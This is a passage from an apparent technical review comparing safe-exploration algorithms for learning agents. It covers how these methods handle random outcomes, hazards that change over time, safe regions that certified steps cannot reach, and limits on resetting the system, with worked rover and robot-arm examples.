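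In the grid experiments, a move could end on the intended square or on either square diagonally beside it. A rover therefore can't move safely along a ledge one square wide, so the ledge fails the safety test even if it is level. The rover can zigzag along a ledge two squares wide, because every sideways move to the other side lands on the ledge, and some also carry it forward. The test depends only on which outcomes are possible, so errors in their probabilities don't compromise safety, but omitting a possible outcome can.

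The comparison used a version of GoOSE that checked its next intended square before each move. Moves succeeded only 35 per cent of the time in the grid worlds. The second set of tests used continuous positions with random errors, and the algorithm no longer guaranteed a way back:

| Test | Trials per method | Unsafe, GoOSE version | Unsafe, Shinde and colleagues | Reached goal safely, GoOSE version | Reached goal safely, Shinde and colleagues |
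|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |

Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings, so the two problems can compound each other.

#### When the randomness is unknown too

Shinde and colleagues' robot knows the range of possible skids in advance. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agent chooses among control plans, such as a sequence of directions in which to accelerate. It runs each chosen plan many times and estimates where the system ends up and how likely it is to be safe. Smoothness lets it predict the same quantities for untried plans. It certifies a plan if a pessimistic estimate of the probability that the system is safe is at least 1 − ε at each moment of the run.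 Since the limit applies to each moment separately, the chance of a violation at some point in the run can exceed ε.

This method is only a first stage, in which the agent always picks the certified plan with the greatest uncertainty and stops when all uncertainties fall below a limit η. It then returns a set of certified plans for later use. The theorem requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the agent needs at most about 1/η³ plans, and running each of N plans about N³ times is enough. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on the total number of runs by 4,096.

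In a simulated test, strict thresholds also left the agent unable to predict accurately how safe most plans were. After 1,000 iterations with ε = 0.1, its safety predictions for randomly chosen plans had a mean squared error of 0.70, where 1 is the worst possible. Without any safety threshold, the error was 0.002.

When each trial carries an accepted risk, a longer exploration stage increases the expected number of failures. With a 10 per cent chance of failure per trial, 100 exploratory trials would produce about ten failures. An agent that needs fewer trials would have fewer failures, unless the designer of the longer stage lowers ε. A joint or goal-directed agent can also learn from moves that don't go as planned, as SageDynX does. But Shinde and colleagues compared two goal-directed methods, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared thresholds for a separate exploration stage, so neither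 experiment compares a separate stage with joint or goal-directed exploration.

### Hazards that change after certification

What is safe can change over time. Sand can drift across a rover's route, and a patient may tolerate less stimulation in week ten than in week one. A frozen safe set cannot reflect such changes, and neither can ordinary SafeOpt, because its safe set never shrinks.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a joint method in which certificates can expire. At each step, it widens each previous interval by the maximum amount the safety function could have changed, then intersects the result with the interval from the current model. It recomputes the safe set from these bounds and stops if the set is empty.

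Suppose the rover's bounds on g in one square are 6 and 10, the threshold is 0, and g can change by at most 0.5 per step. If the rover learns nothing new about that square, the bounds widen to 4 and 12 after four steps. The algorithm also subtracts 0.5 from the lower bound for the coming step, so with L = 2 the distance within which it can use the square to certify others falls from 2.75 to 1.75 metres. On the twelfth step, it can no longer use the square's bounds to certify even the square itself.

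A two-stage agent could use the same arithmetic to calculate how long each state in its frozen set stays safe. A state with a margin of 6 stays safe for 12 steps, and one with a margin of 0.5 for a single step. The agent could then remove each state when its time runs out, without taking any readings, but it would lose the states at the edge of the set first and eventually all of them.

All of this requires slow change. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) studies how to avoid every violation when the constraint can change by at most a fixed amount between steps. Its method plans with a tightened constraint, and the paper warns that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee. If change is predictable, an agent could act before it happens. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes generating the safety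 constraints from a forecast of future conditions, so the certificate is only as reliable as the forecast.

A better description of the state can keep old readings useful for longer. In another of Shinde and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to push its way past identical-looking containers of different weights without tipping them too far. The containers moved whenever the arm touched them, so the agent recorded its position relative to each one, which kept earlier readings useful after a push. The safe set on the table could still shrink, and the agent then had to expand it again from the new arrangement. Over 55 simulated trials, the version that ignored randomness tipped a container too far in 51 per cent. The full method did so in 4 per cent, or in none when it assumed slightly more randomness.

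#### Reopening the first stage

Defenders of two-stage methods can reply that the agent can map the region again. In the twelve-cell corridor, a survey from cell 4 to cell 10 and back takes 12 moves and loses 9.9 in reward. Repeating it every 500 steps reduces the agent's reward by about 2 per cent, and repeating it every 50 steps by about 20 per cent. If the agent only needs to keep its certificate for cell 4, it can step back to cell 3, take a reading there and return, which loses 0.9 in reward. Doing this even every 50 steps reduces its reward by less than 2 per cent.

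The agent also needs a rule for when to reopen the first stage. A fixed timetable may be too slow. Continued safety readings during the second stage could provide a warning, but the agent would then have to keep updating its safety model, which would use much of the computing time saved by freezing the set. The first stage must also restart while some of the old certificates are still valid, because if all those around the agent have expired, it has no certified move left.

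Interleaving has an advantage when hazards change, provided that the algorithm also widens its old bounds. The advantage is smaller for an agent that has settled into a usual route, because it updates its map only along that route. The rest of the map becomes outdated as quickly as one that is never updated. These conclusions follow from how the algorithms work rather than from an experiment that compared the schedules under changing hazards.

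### Safe regions that certified steps cannot reach

Suppose cell 5 of the corridor is unsafe and cell 9 gives a reward of 2 per step. No method that takes only certified steps will reach cell 9, whether it maps the corridor first or pursues reward throughout. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adds that a poor seed combined with cautious settings can keep an agent from expanding beyond its small starting region, so it settles for the best option there.

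An agent may also be unable to certify a safe route that connects two parts of a region. If the only pass between two plains is within the safety limit by only half a degree, an agent that works to an accuracy of 1 degree may never certify it. Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe such bottlenecks among plans whose safety is close to the limit. A goal-directed agent could work to a finer accuracy at the pass alone, while a two-stage agent with one stopping rule for the whole map would need that accuracy everywhere, which would take many more readings.

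Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues designed GoSafeOpt in 2023 to cross real gaps between safe regions. It tunes the controller of a physical system, such as a robot arm, so an option is a set of controller settings and a trial is a run that lasts for some time. The algorithm first explores around the seed in certified steps, as SafeOpt does, and records the states the arm passes through. These records show which controllers can safely take over from which states.

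GoSafeOpt then tries uncertified settings far from the known ones. If the arm gets close to the edge of the recorded states, a known safe controller takes over for the rest of the run. If the run ends without a takeover, the new settings count as safe, and the algorithm explores around them in certified steps again.

GoSafeOpt further assumes that the agent can observe the system during a trial and intervene before harm occurs. Safety must therefore depend on the states the system passes through, and those states must not change too far between checks. A robot arm that starts to drift can meet these conditions, but a stimulation pattern that hurts immediately cannot. GoSafeOpt also jumps only between parameter settings, so a rover separated from its target by a cliff would still have to drive across it.

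When there is a real gap between safe regions, it makes little difference whether safety verification and reward optimisation are separated or interleaved. To cross the gap, the agent needs a backup, or a second seed on the other side, and either design could use these. GoSafeOpt returns to local exploration whenever it discovers a new safe region, much like a two-stage method that goes back to its first stage.

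### When the agent cannot start again

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL learn in episodes, so someone or something must reset the system at the start of each one. In a simulator, resetting is almost effortless. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give chemical reactors as a harder case, since operators can often reset a batch only before irreversible reactions begin.

In their method, the agent learns to estimate both safety and the probability that a run will end in a region from which a reset is possible. It accepts a plan only if a pessimistic estimate of that probability is at least 1 − ξ, and it must know one such plan at the start. In their experiment, the reset region was a disc of radius 2.5 in the middle of a square 20 units wide, and a built-in controller steered the system back towards it.

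With ξ = 0.1, up to one run in ten may end in a state that does not allow a reset, so the chance that 20 runs in a row all allow one could be as low as 12 per cent. A designer who cannot send someone to fetch the robot needs a much smaller ξ, which leaves fewer plans to explore.

Separating the two stages is practical in this situation because engineers can supervise the first stage in a laboratory, reset the system by hand, and deploy it only when it no longer needs to explore. A joint agent that explores in episodes does useful work while it learns, but it needs resets for as long as it keeps learning. SageDynX avoids these resets by learning in one continuous run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues did not run a joint method under the same reset limits, so their results do not show whether a separate or a joint schedule would need fewer resets.
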